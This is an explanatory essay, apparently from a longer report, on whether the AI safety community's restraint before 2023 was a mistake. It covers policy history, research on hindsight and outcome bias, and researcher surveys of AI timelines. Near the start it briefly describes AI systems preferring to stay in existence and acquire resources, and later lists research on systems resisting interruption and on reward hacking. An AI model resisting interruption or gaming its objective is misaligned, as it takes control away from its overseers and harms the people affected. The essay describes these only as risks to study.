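# Was the AI safety community's political restraint before 2023 a mistake? Judging it by what was knowable at the time

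## What was the political restraint that is now being judged?

The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, funders and organisations that work on the risk of catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence. Before 2023, its members put most of their effort into technical research, academic writing and quiet contact with AI companies and officials. Political restraint refers to their choice to focus on this work and do little public campaigning, lobbying or work to slow the technology down. In November 2022, OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT, and within months politicians were asking about the dangers of AI. Since then, people inside and outside the community have argued over whether the restraint was a mistake.

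The community's central worry is that an advanced AI system may pursue its programmed goal all too well, and that this goal may differ from the one its designers had in mind. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, explained this to the White House in 2016, quoting Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the leading textbook on AI. Russell said that when a system optimises an outcome that depends on only some of the things it can affect, it will often push the rest to extreme values. If people care about one of those things, the result may be very bad for them. He added that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to stay in existence and acquire resources, because both help it finish its task. The worst outcome the community worries about is human extinction.

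Four terms recur in arguments about when and how this might happen. *Timelines* are beliefs about when AI will reach a given level of ability. *High-level machine intelligence* (HLMI) is the term in surveys of researchers for AI that matches or beats humans at most or all work, though the exact definition differs by survey. *Transformative AI* means AI that brings a change as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. A *fast takeoff* is a scenario in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months. The US National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) describes the usual mechanism, in which people set an AI to develop a better AI, that AI develops a better one still, and machines soon far surpass humans. Timelines affect how long anyone has to persuade a government, and takeoff speed affects whether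 the government would see a warning first.

Four organisations are central to this history. MIRI did basic technical research on smarter-than-human AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005, and its staff studied large risks to humanity, including AI. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave research grants and ran two influential conferences, in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, provided much of the money.

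All of this was small. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had three salaried researchers besides its director in its first years and about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic, according to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024), a history by one of its long-serving researchers. FHI expected to spend about £1.3 million in 2017, according to its *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017). Open Philanthropy granted it £13.3 million in 2018, but Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring altogether, and much of the money went unspent.

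### Four choices under one name

Restraint covers four choices that a person could have made in almost any combination, so a verdict on one does not settle the others.

The community ran no mass public campaign, meaning no sustained attempt to recruit large numbers of ordinary people to put pressure on elected politicians. It did reach the public in other ways. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) became a New York Times bestseller, and Sandberg describes an ethos at FHI of taking ideas to publics, officials and entrepreneurs as well as academics. Still, some members thought broad outreach unwise. In 2023 users of LessWrong, a web forum where much of the community talks, had a long discussion titled *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*. One participant, who organises volunteers to build public information sites, wrote that the community's thinkers had very little faith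 in the wider public conversation and sometimes actively discouraged people from trying to reach it.

The community also did not lobby for binding law on advanced AI. At least two of the four organisations explained why in writing. In its 2016 advice to the White House, MIRI wrote, "we recommend against broad regulatory interventions in this space." It cited experts' high uncertainty about the future of AI and the near-term good that AI research could do, and it wanted the effort to go into technical safety research instead. Open Philanthropy's 2019 write-up of a large policy grant, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, raised a similar concern, listing among the risks that regulation of AI "could be premature and might be harmful at this time." The absence of lobbying was therefore, at least in part, a judgement that identifiable people defended, which makes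 it easier to assess than a plain omission.

On whether to slow AI down, FLI's stated view was that civilisation has to win a race between the power of technology and the wisdom to manage it, and that the way to win was "not to impede the former, but to accelerate the latter" by supporting safety research. The line appears in MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) because the Niskanen Center, a think tank that dismissed doomsday scenarios as fit for science fiction, had quoted it to the government with approval. MIRI took a slightly different position. It warned that developers who fear losing a race will cut corners on safety, and it asked policymakers to create incentives for them to cooperate, perhaps through multinational projects. But this was advice for the long term, and MIRI asked nobody to slow down in 2016. It is unclear when that changed, though one participant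 in the LessWrong discussion thought that MIRI had begun to talk about slowing AI at some point in the 2010s.

Preparation is a separate choice, because it commits nobody to a campaign. Someone who thought lobbying pointless in 2016 could still have trained people, drafted measures, made contacts and written public materials in case politicians later became willing to listen. On the whole, the community did little of this. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, a researcher who had gone to work at an AI company wrote that the speed of the change had come as a surprise, and that with warning they would have wanted more "huge asks" ready (an ask is a specific measure that an advocate requests from a government). The researcher had assumed that the asks would grow bolder gradually, as more people were persuaded. *Advanced AI Governance*, a later literature review, found more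 organised work on characterising the problem than on drafting concrete proposals.

Some people did prepare, though. In the spring of 2017, Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), led a workshop on measures that could be put in place quickly if AI advanced much faster than the median forecast, the date by which forecasters give it even odds of arriving. FHI reported the workshop in its update for that quarter, together with a career guide to AI policy by Miles Brundage that was meant to bring more people into the field. People at Oxford were therefore thinking about how to prepare for an early surprise five years before ChatGPT, so preparation cannot have been held back because nobody had thought of it.

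### The policy work that did happen

The restraint was partial. Members of the community advised governments throughout the period, and much of that work left a paper trail.

The community's political engagement began modestly. In 2014 Toby Ord and Nick Beckstead of FHI contributed a chapter to the annual report of the British government's chief scientific adviser. The chapter was about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom spoke at the United Nations in October 2015 about international security and the emergence of AI. Sandberg also names eight FHI researchers, including Bostrom and Ord, whom the British parliament invited to give presentations over the years.

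The United States offered a larger opening in 2016. The White House science office held workshops on AI and asked the public for comments, and 161 responses came in. MIRI sent one. Bostrom sent another for FHI, and MIRI published an extract, in which he recommended four research topics:

- keeping a learning system on course when human feedback is sparse (scalable oversight)
- removing a system's incentive to resist being interrupted (interruptibility)
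- stopping it from satisfying the letter of its objective in destructive ways (reward hacking)
- inferring what people want without asking them directly (value learning)

Each of these was a request for research, and none would have placed a duty on a company.

That October the government published a plan for its own research spending, the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2016). Jason Matheny, then director of the US intelligence community's research agency, was one of the two co-chairs of the task force behind it. Open Philanthropy's staff later described him as unusually attentive to risks from emerging technologies. The fourth of the plan's seven strategies, on the safety and security of AI systems, includes a short passage on "long-term AI safety and value-alignment". The passage considers software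 that rewrites itself and calls for research on confining such systems and on inferring their users' values. The plan's references include FLI's open letter on research priorities. Staff from about a dozen agencies sat on the task force, so the passage can't be credited to Matheny alone. Still, the community's concerns had reached a federal document while most of the field thought them far-fetched. But the Council's companion report, published the same month, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy."

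Academic research on AI governance developed alongside this. The political scientist Allan Dafoe joined FHI in 2017 to set up its Governance of AI Program and published a research agenda in 2018. Further work included a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which came out of an FHI workshop, and a 2020 proposal for a "windfall clause" to share the profits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them with its private developers. The programme became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university to become an independent organisation, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

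The biggest single investment came in January 2019, when Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington, with Matheny as its head. That was $11 million a year, about six times what FHI had expected to spend in 2017. CSET's job was to give officials nonpartisan analysis of AI and security and to train people for policy posts. Open Philanthropy was preparing for demands for government action, which it expected to become more frequent if AI research kept up its pace, and it wanted good advice to be available when they did. But the staff who wrote up the grant also feared that CSET might attract regulation too early, and were reassured by their belief that it shared their caution. The centre grew fast, and later reported more than 50 full-time staff, more than 120 publications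 and over $100 million in funding for 2019 to 2025.

Ord took the wider subject of existential risk to the United Nations. His colleague Sandberg records that Ord advised the office of the Secretary-General on existential risk and the interests of future generations, and contributed to the UN's 2020 Human Development Report. In September 2021 the Secretary-General published *Our Common Agenda*, which discusses existential risk and "long-termism" by name. finm and ab (2021) summarised it for the community in *Major UN report discusses existential risk and future generations (summary)* and took it as a sign of unexpectedly strong interest. The UN was now using the community's terms, though they covered pandemics and other threats as well as AI. In the same year Ord and ten co-authors, several of them from the AI governance field, published a report on how Britain could withstand extreme risks.

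Most of this work was expert advice, research and training for officials. The clearest exception is FLI's open letter of July 2015, in which members of the community publicly called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. They made no comparable effort on the general-purpose systems they feared most.

### From ChatGPT to the end of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, giving the AI safety community its greatest political opportunity. The community's worst scandal had come earlier that month, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had become a major donor to the community, collapsed amid allegations of fraud. OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later, FLI published an open letter asking AI developers to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in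 San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Governments acted in the autumn. On 30 October President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the US government. On 1 and 2 November Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union endorsed a joint declaration. In December EU negotiators reached a political agreement on the AI Act, a binding law that covers general-purpose models. Two of the older organisations have also changed their positions. The Future of Life Institute now presses for strong implementation of the AI Act and for a new international agency to govern AI. MIRI advised against broad regulation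 in 2016 but has since urged the US government, in its *Response to RFI on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, to restrict the spread of dangerous AI.

The earlier restraint now has critics and defenders, many of them in the community itself. In *Why was the AI Alignment community so unprepared*, the opening post asked why nobody had prepared plans years in advance for persuading the wider world, and one reply said the movement had "dropped the ball pretty hard on basic prep." Others answered that the field had been tiny and its members could not have known which policies to ask for. One commenter rejected the premise and credited the good reception of 2023 to twenty years of groundwork. Another agreed that people had made mistakes but complained of "massive hindsight bias" in the question. The person who asked it conceded the point and said they had genuinely wanted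 to know why the path had not been clear before.

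## How do hindsight and outcome bias distort a verdict, and what would a fair one ask?

The LessWrong commenter who complained of "massive hindsight bias" was using a term from psychology for people's tendency, once they know an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. Outcome bias is the separate error of rating a decision by its result, even when the decider had the same information and options whichever way things turned out.

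Suppose that in 2016 the evidence supported a 10% chance that politicians would become receptive to warnings about AI by 2023. A critic with hindsight bias will overestimate what people could foresee and think that the evidence supported 20% or 30%. A critic with outcome bias may accept the 10% figure but still judge the choice to rely on it more harshly because politicians did become receptive.

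### How a known outcome changes the forecast

The founding experiments on hindsight are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in a medical journal in 2003. More than 350 students in Israel read short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes, which for the war included a British victory and a stalemate. One group read only the account. Four other groups read the same account with an extra sentence that presented a different one of the four outcomes as true, so three of these groups were told something false. All the students then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been.

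In all 24 comparisons, students gave an outcome a higher probability if they had read that it happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. In one group of English speakers, the estimate for a British victory rose from 34% to 57%. Fischhoff also calculated that reading that an outcome had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it, and that the effect was strongest for outcomes that had seemed unlikely. Since each group read about a different outcome and found that outcome more foreseeable, the students can't all have been learning what the account really implied.

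The outcome students read about also affected how relevant they thought the facts were. Fischhoff asked them to rate each detail's relevance from one to seven. One detail was that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who had read of a British victory rated it 5.8, while those who had read of a Gurkha victory or no outcome rated it between 4.1 and 4.3. The same thing can happen to anyone who reads the history of AI after ChatGPT. Signs of rapid progress stand out, and equally public signs that pointed the other way are easy to overlook. Fischhoff compared hindsight to solving a maze backwards, which hides the places where a person starting from the entrance could have got lost.

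He then tested whether people can set an outcome aside when asked. He told 80 students to answer as if they did not know what had happened, but their estimates for the reported outcome were still 9.2 points too high. He asked another 94 to guess the answers of students elsewhere who did not know the outcome, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. A critic who judges what AI strategists should have expected in 2016 faces much the same task as this last group.

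People also misremember forecasts they actually made. Before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and then the Soviet Union, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, asked students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the same students, without having warned them, to recall their estimates. About three quarters of the students generally remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when they were asked two weeks after their forecast and 84% when they were asked three to six months after it. The effect was weaker for events they thought had not happened, where 57% remembered giving lower probabilities than they had.

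The CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence thought this matched the experience of intelligence analysts, who rarely appear very surprised by events. Many participants in the argument over political restraint are also recalling what they expected years earlier. A memory of having seen the change coming is therefore weak evidence unless a dated document supports it. A memory of surprise is somewhat better evidence, because hindsight bias usually makes people remember being less surprised than they were, although someone who wants an excuse has a motive to report surprise.

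The students' original forecasts of the Nixon trips were accurate on the whole, but events they considered unlikely happened more often than they had predicted. They later believed that 10% of the events they had given a 0% chance had occurred, and 16% of those they had given a 5% chance. Someone who says today that a forecast from 2016 underestimated the chance of an early surprise could therefore be showing hindsight bias, or could have spotted a real and common error.

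### How a known outcome changes the rating of a choice

In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) told people the odds behind each decision, so they didn't have to guess what was foreseeable. In the first experiment, 20 undergraduates at the University of Pennsylvania read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. The man survives in one version and dies in another, and the students rated the physician's decision in each from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The average was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs of medical cases, students rated the successful decision higher 44% of the time and the failed one higher 9%.

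Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they should have taken the outcome into account. Seven said no and one was unsure. Four of the eight said they had ignored it, yet all four had rated successes higher than failures.

The second experiment included a case that resembles restraint, because a physician decides not to order a test. A woman has a 5% chance of having a cancer, and she and her physician have agreed not to treat it at once unless the chance is at least 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers, but it would also raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%, so the X-ray could not change the treatment and the physician is right to skip it. On a scale from 30 to −30, students rated this decision −1.0 when the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 when she turned out to have cancer. They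 rated ordering the useless X-ray much higher, at 16.8 and 11.2 respectively. So people may judge a decision not to act more harshly both because the result was bad and because they generally prefer doing something.

Ratings of a decision also depend on how the other option would have turned out. In a third experiment, a man chose a certain $200 over an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his choice 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. A critic who pictures a successful political campaign in 2016 makes a similar comparison on weaker grounds, because the students knew the gamble's result, while nobody knows what a campaign would have achieved.

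Outcome bias can lead people to trust the worse of two deciders. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each winning $20 if the card is red. One deck has equal numbers of red and black cards and the other has an unknown mix. In one version, the classmate draws from the unknown deck, puts the card back and then switches to the ordinary deck. Switching is sensible if the first card was black, which suggests that the unknown deck has few reds, and a mistake if it was red. But when the classmate switched after a red card and won again, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate choose for them in future and one became less willing. When the classmate switched after a black card and lost again, three became more willing and 12 less, although this classmate had made the better decision.

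Baron and Hershey think people overextend a rule that usually works. Bad results often come from bad decisions, and a judge who doesn't know what the decider knew can reasonably infer some of it from the result. In these experiments the judges had all the decider's information, so the result gave them no further evidence about the quality of the choice.

### A precaution judged before and after a flood

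American negligence law deals with a problem much like that of political restraint, since courts must often decide whether somebody should have taken a precaution that would have prevented a disaster. A common standard comes from Judge Learned Hand. If B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss, then a party is negligent when it leaves out a precaution for which

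B < P × L.

The law requires jurors to judge a party by the probability it should have estimated beforehand. *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* (Kamin and Rachlinski, 1995) tested whether people can do this.

Seventy-six Stanford undergraduates watched slides and listened to about half an hour of recorded testimony about a new drawbridge in Duluth. Ice and debris could jam under the bridge in winter and flood the riverbank. An operator who could raise the bridge in time would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would do about $1 million of damage, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. The evidence was mixed. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years, though never the height of the bridge. A city engineer warned that debris could form a dam. One dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in ten winters, while a retired colleague thought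 he remembered four or five cases in 40 years.

One group heard this evidence at a planning hearing, before anything had happened, and 24% of them wanted to hire the operator. The others heard it at a trial, after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery, and 57% of them found that the city should have hired the operator. So most of the people who knew about the flood condemned a decision that about three quarters of the first group had made.

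The estimates changed much less than the verdicts. The mean estimate of the yearly chance of a flood was about 9% before the flood and 13% after it, calculated from the averages that Kamin and Rachlinski report. Those four points mattered so much because they straddled the 10% threshold. Hindsight distorts a verdict most when the decision was close. If a precaution would have been worth taking at a chance of 1%, the verdict would be the same whether the reasonable estimate was 9% or 13%.

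The study's results call for caution for two reasons. Some students may have first decided whether the city was to blame, then picked a probability above or below 10% to match. And nobody knows the true chance of a flood in an invented case, so we can't tell from the gap between the groups which one judged better. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest that people may underestimate the likelihood of events that haven't happened yet, which they call a foresight bias. That is a problem for defenders of restraint, because a forecast can be poor even if most people in a field shared it.

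### How large and how reliable the effects are

Two meta-analyses of hindsight bias roughly agree on its average size. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small average effect, a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the size of the estimate, which is equivalent to about 0.35 standard deviations. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the typical person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of the people who do not. The 2004 paper also found that the effect was smaller for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

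Replications of the original work have had mixed results. FORRT, a research-training network that keeps a public record of replications, lists three attempts to replicate Fischhoff's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021 with 890 participants, using the experiment in which people try to ignore what they know. The other two failed, including one in 2025 by Seda and colleagues, who concluded that the founding experiment replicates poorly. Chen and colleagues also repeated a related 1977 experiment, from *On the psychology of experimental surprises*, with 608 participants. FORRT lists an average effect of 0.40 for it, close to the pooled figure.

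Hindsight bias is therefore probably real on average and fairly modest. It is enough to swing a close verdict, but a defender of restraint still has to examine a critic's evidence, which may be good, rather than dismiss it as hindsight.

The evidence for outcome bias is stronger. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 participants in a preregistered study, *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare the success with the failure. On the same scale from 3 to −3, participants rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. The effect was 1.10 standard deviations when the physician made the decision and 0.77 when the patient did, two to three times the pooled figure for hindsight bias.

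Aiyer and colleagues also asked whether the outcome *should* count. Only 44 people said it should not, and even they rated successes higher. Most of the others thought it should, with averages above four on a five-point scale. Almost none of the students Baron and Hershey questioned in 1988 had thought so. Some people who judge the AI safety community by what happened after 2022 may also be applying a standard they would defend if asked. In that case the disagreement is over the standard, and pointing out a bias won't resolve it.

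### Which remedies work

Warnings do little against hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski review experiments in which researchers told people about the bias, urged them to try harder, made the task more personally relevant or rewarded unbiased answers. None of this helped. In their own study, the judge told some of the students at the trial that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of all the ways events could have gone differently. Of these students, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of those who heard no warning. The AI safety community has long taken an interest in this research, and a LessWrong post called *Hindsight bias* retells the Gurkha experiment. But the experiments on warnings suggest that knowing about the bias gives its members little protection from it.

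Making people argue for other outcomes reduces hindsight bias more than telling them to imagine those outcomes. In the successful studies that Kamin and Rachlinski cite, participants had to state reasons why something else might have happened, or list the facts that supported each possibility. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Even that may overstate the benefit, because Guilbault and colleagues found that studies which tried to reduce the bias did not, on average, find less of it. To apply the method to 2016, a judge would write down how deep learning could have stalled, or how a public campaign could have turned politicians against the whole subject, and would support each story with evidence from that year.

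Lawyers have proposed splitting trials so that the jurors who decide on negligence do not hear about the damage. That is impossible here, since everyone knows about ChatGPT. But a reviewer can at least rely on forecasts, grant write-ups and policy submissions from before 2023 instead of memory. Fischhoff and Beyth could measure the error in their students' recollections only because they had kept the original questionnaires.

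Outcome bias calls for a different remedy, because a judge can have the probabilities right and still rate a decision lower because it turned out badly. Aiyer and colleagues cite 2016 work by Sezer and others in which people showed less outcome bias after their attention was drawn to the deciders' intentions. When a decision has turned out badly, Baron and Hershey similarly advise reviewing it from the decider's point of view at the time.

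People should still learn from events. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, a later replication attempt, describes a 2023 study by Groß and colleagues in which people who learned the true values of some objects showed hindsight bias but also made better estimates of new ones. The bias may be partly a by-product of learning. What people have learned since 2022 should improve their next forecast, and it becomes a problem only when they assume that somebody deciding in 2016 already knew it.

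### Three senses of "wrong"

A judge free of both biases still needs a standard. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out three in *On What Matters* (2011). An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the agent's beliefs were true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong assuming the truth of what the available evidence gave the agent decisive reason to believe.

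The same decision can be right by one of these standards and wrong by another. If a physician gives a patient the standard drug for an illness and the patient dies from an allergy that no test could have detected, the prescription was wrong on the facts but right on the evidence and on the physician's beliefs. If a second physician prescribes a useless drug on a sincere hunch, without opening the patient's file, the prescription may be right on that physician's beliefs, but it is wrong on the evidence, even if the patient happens to recover.

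Part of the quarrel over political restraint comes from this ambiguity. A critic who calls the restraint a mistake may mean that the world would have been better off in 2023 if people had campaigned earlier. A defender who replies that nobody could have known is talking about the evidence available at the time. Both can be right. The critic's fact-relative claim is harder to assess, even in hindsight, because it depends on what an earlier campaign would have achieved.

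The evidence-relative standard is the fairest of the three for judging people. The fact-relative standard requires them to see the future. The belief-relative standard is too lenient, because anyone who held a comfortable belief firmly enough would pass, however little evidence supported it.

Parfit's best-known illustration also shows why a sensible choice need not aim at the best result. A hundred miners are trapped in one of two shafts as the water rises, and the rescuers do not know which. They can close one of three floodgates. The first saves all 100 if the miners are in shaft A and nobody if they are in shaft B, and the second does the reverse. The third saves 90 wherever they are. If the two shafts are equally likely, the first and second gates each save 50 people on average, so the rescuers should close the third, even though they know another gate would save more. A critic who later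 learns where the miners were can correctly say which gate would have saved all 100, but it would be unfair to blame the rescuers for not closing it, because they did not know which one it was.

People facing an uncertain future often have an option like the third gate, one that is never the best but does tolerably well in every case. If AI might arrive soon or late, preparing for an early arrival without staking everything on it could be such an option. A judge who compares only a full campaign with no political activity at all will miss it.

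### When ignorance is no excuse

The evidence-relative standard is ambiguous because "available evidence" could mean what a person had or what they could have obtained. If it means only what they had, people can avoid blame by not looking for more.

In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the American philosopher Holly Smith asks whether someone who is to blame for their ignorance is also to blame for the wrong they do because of it. In her central example, a doctor treats a premature baby's breathing difficulties with a high concentration of oxygen, which severely damages the baby's eyes. The doctor sincerely believes the treatment is right, but has not read a recent issue of a medical journal that explained the danger. If the doctor is at fault, the fault lies in the earlier failure to read the journal. Smith calls this failure a *benighting act*, one that leaves a person ignorant when it matters,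 and distinguishes it from the later *unwitting* wrongful act. People can leave themselves ignorant by failing to investigate, or by failing to draw a conclusion from evidence they already have.

Judging the earlier act separately helps to prevent outcome bias. Two doctors who neglect the journal in the same circumstances are equally careless, even if only one later treats such a baby. Similarly, a strategist who ignored the evidence on AI progress in 2016 was careless whether or not ChatGPT followed in 2022. A strategist who studied that evidence thoroughly but reached the wrong answer was not careless.

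Nobody can read everything, so people are to blame for their ignorance only when further inquiry would have been worth the trouble. As Baron and Hershey's X-ray example illustrates, an inquiry is not worth making if it could not change the decision. Suppose a small research institute in 2016 would have stuck to technical work whatever a survey of American voters showed. It might deserve criticism for inflexibility, but not for failing to commission the survey. If a few weeks of talking to congressional staff could have changed its plans, not talking to them is harder to excuse.

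How much inquiry to expect also depends on the stakes and the decision-maker's resources. People who believed that human extinction was a serious possibility had more reason than most to check the assumptions behind their strategy. But a nonprofit with a handful of staff could not investigate as much as a foundation that could spend $55 million on a think tank.

### The questions and the possible findings

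*Evidence of the time* can therefore mean what a decider knew, or could have found out with reasonable effort, on the date of the decision. A fair verdict on that basis needs answers to five questions:

1. What did the decider know on that date?
2. What else could the decider have found out with reasonable effort?
3. Which options did the decider have, including partial ones?
4. What could the decider have expected each option to bring, for good and for ill?
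5. Did the decider look hard enough, given the stakes?

Answering the fourth question takes more than a best guess about when AI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2060 and a 10% chance by 2030. Whether to prepare for 2030 depends on the 10% chance, how much harm preparation would avert if AI came that early, and what preparation would cost. Preparation that cost $1 million would be worthwhile if it averted more than $10 million of harm in the early scenario. Someone who decided to wait because of the 2060 date could therefore be making a poor decision based on a reasonable, even correct, forecast.

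Hand's formula needs two changes before it fits politics. The operator in Duluth was sure to prevent the flood, whereas a campaign may achieve nothing. If E is the share of the loss that an action can be expected to prevent, the condition becomes B < P × E × L. B must also include the harm a campaign could do, as well as the money spent on it. A campaign could produce a bad law, make the subject partisan or use up goodwill that its organisers would need later. Open Philanthropy's worry about premature regulation was of this kind. A loss as great as extinction does not by itself justify a campaign, because it also increases the harm done by a campaign that backfires and makes extinction more likely.

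The questions apply to one decision by one person or organisation at a time. An organisation might have been right not to lobby in 2016 but wrong to have no proposals ready. A choice that was sound in 2016 can also become unsound as evidence builds up, so someone who never reconsidered it may be at fault only for the later years.

If a choice did turn out badly, four findings are possible. The bridge in Duluth can illustrate them all, with some invented details.

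| Finding | What it means | How it might look in Duluth |
|---|---|---|
| Bad luck | The forecast was sound and the choice followed from it, but something unlikely happened. | The city puts the chance of a flood at 5%. That is the true figure, and the flood comes anyway. |
| A reasonable forecast that proved wrong | The evidence of the time supported the forecast, but the world did not work as that evidence suggested. | The city relies on 60 years of river records. The new bridge traps ice in a way that no engineer could have predicted, and the true chance is 20%. |
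| A careless forecast | Evidence within reach would have changed the forecast. | The city settles on 5% without reading its own engineer's memo, which would have raised the figure to 15%. |
| A choice that did not follow from the forecast | The decider's own forecast called for a different choice. | The city puts the chance at 15% and still refuses to spend $100,000 to avoid an expected loss of $150,000. |

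Judged on the evidence of the time, a decision was a mistake only if the forecast behind it was careless, the choice did not follow from the forecast, or both. To show that the forecast was careless, a critic has to name the evidence the decider missed, show that it was available when the decision was made, and explain why it should have changed the forecast. To show that the choice did not follow, the critic can take the decider's published forecast as given and show that it already justified doing something else.

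Bad luck and a reasonable forecast that proved wrong are harder to tell apart, because a single surprise is compatible with both. An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so its occurrence does not refute the forecast. The forecaster's reasons are better evidence. If someone in 2016 expected slow progress because they thought the methods of the time would soon reach a limit, and those methods then kept improving well past it, the forecast failed because of faulty reasoning rather than bad luck. Whether the reasoning was also careless depends on what a diligent person could have learned about those methods in 2016.

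## What did surveys of AI researchers say about when human-level AI would arrive?

Between 2012 and 2019, five teams asked AI researchers when machines would match or beat humans at most or all work. The median date for a 50% chance of this ranged from 2040 to the late 2060s across the surveys. Strategists in the AI safety community almost certainly knew about these results, because members of the community ran three of the five surveys. It is less clear how much the strategists could rely on them.

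### The five surveys

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, wrote to about 550 people between November 2012 and May 2013 and received 170 responses (31%). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could do most jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. They asked for the years by which the chance of HLMI would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. They published a short version of the results in 2014.

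The 2040 figure strongly reflects the views of enthusiasts. The largest of the four groups that Müller and Bostrom surveyed, with 72 responses, had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, a field whose members want to build human-level AI directly. That group's median year for a 50% chance was also 2040. The 100 most-cited living AI researchers are a better guide to the profession, and the 29 who replied gave median years of 2024, 2050 and 2070 for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. All these medians are somewhat too early because they exclude people who answered "never", which 4% did for a 50% chance and 17% did for a 90% chance.

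For the next survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) used a broader sample. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 (about 21%) responded. They left the subject out of the invitation to avoid attracting people with strong views. They also defined HLMI more strictly, as machines that could do "every task better and more cheaply than human workers." The respondents' combined forecast, made in the early summer of 2016, was a 10% chance of HLMI within nine years (by 2025) and a 50% chance within 45 years (by 2061).

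Two other surveys got broadly similar answers. In 2017 the computer scientist Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a wider range of specialists. According to Grace and colleagues, the median date by which AI experts gave even odds of human-level AI was 2061, and the median for roboticists was 2065. In the summer of 2018 Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed people at three AI conferences. The respondents' median forecasts gave even odds that within 25 years AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do, and that within 50 years it could automate 99%.

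In the autumn of 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed authors from the same two machine learning conferences for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They contacted 2,652 authors, of whom about 20% responded and 289 gave usable forecasts for human-level AI. They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered in 2016 and could match 49 of them to their earlier forecasts.

| Survey | Forecasts used | Response rate | What the machines must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
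|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13, all groups | up to 170 | 31% | Most professions, as well as a typical human | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| The same, most-cited authors | up to 29 | 29% | As above | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | from 352 respondents | 21% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| The same answers, recalculated by Zhang and colleagues | as above | 21% | As above | 2032 | 2058 | 2106 |
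| Zhang and colleagues, 2019, new respondents | 289 | 20% | Over 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2034 | 2060 | 2107 |
| The same, people from the 2016 survey | 49 | 24% | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2042 | 2076 | 2134 |

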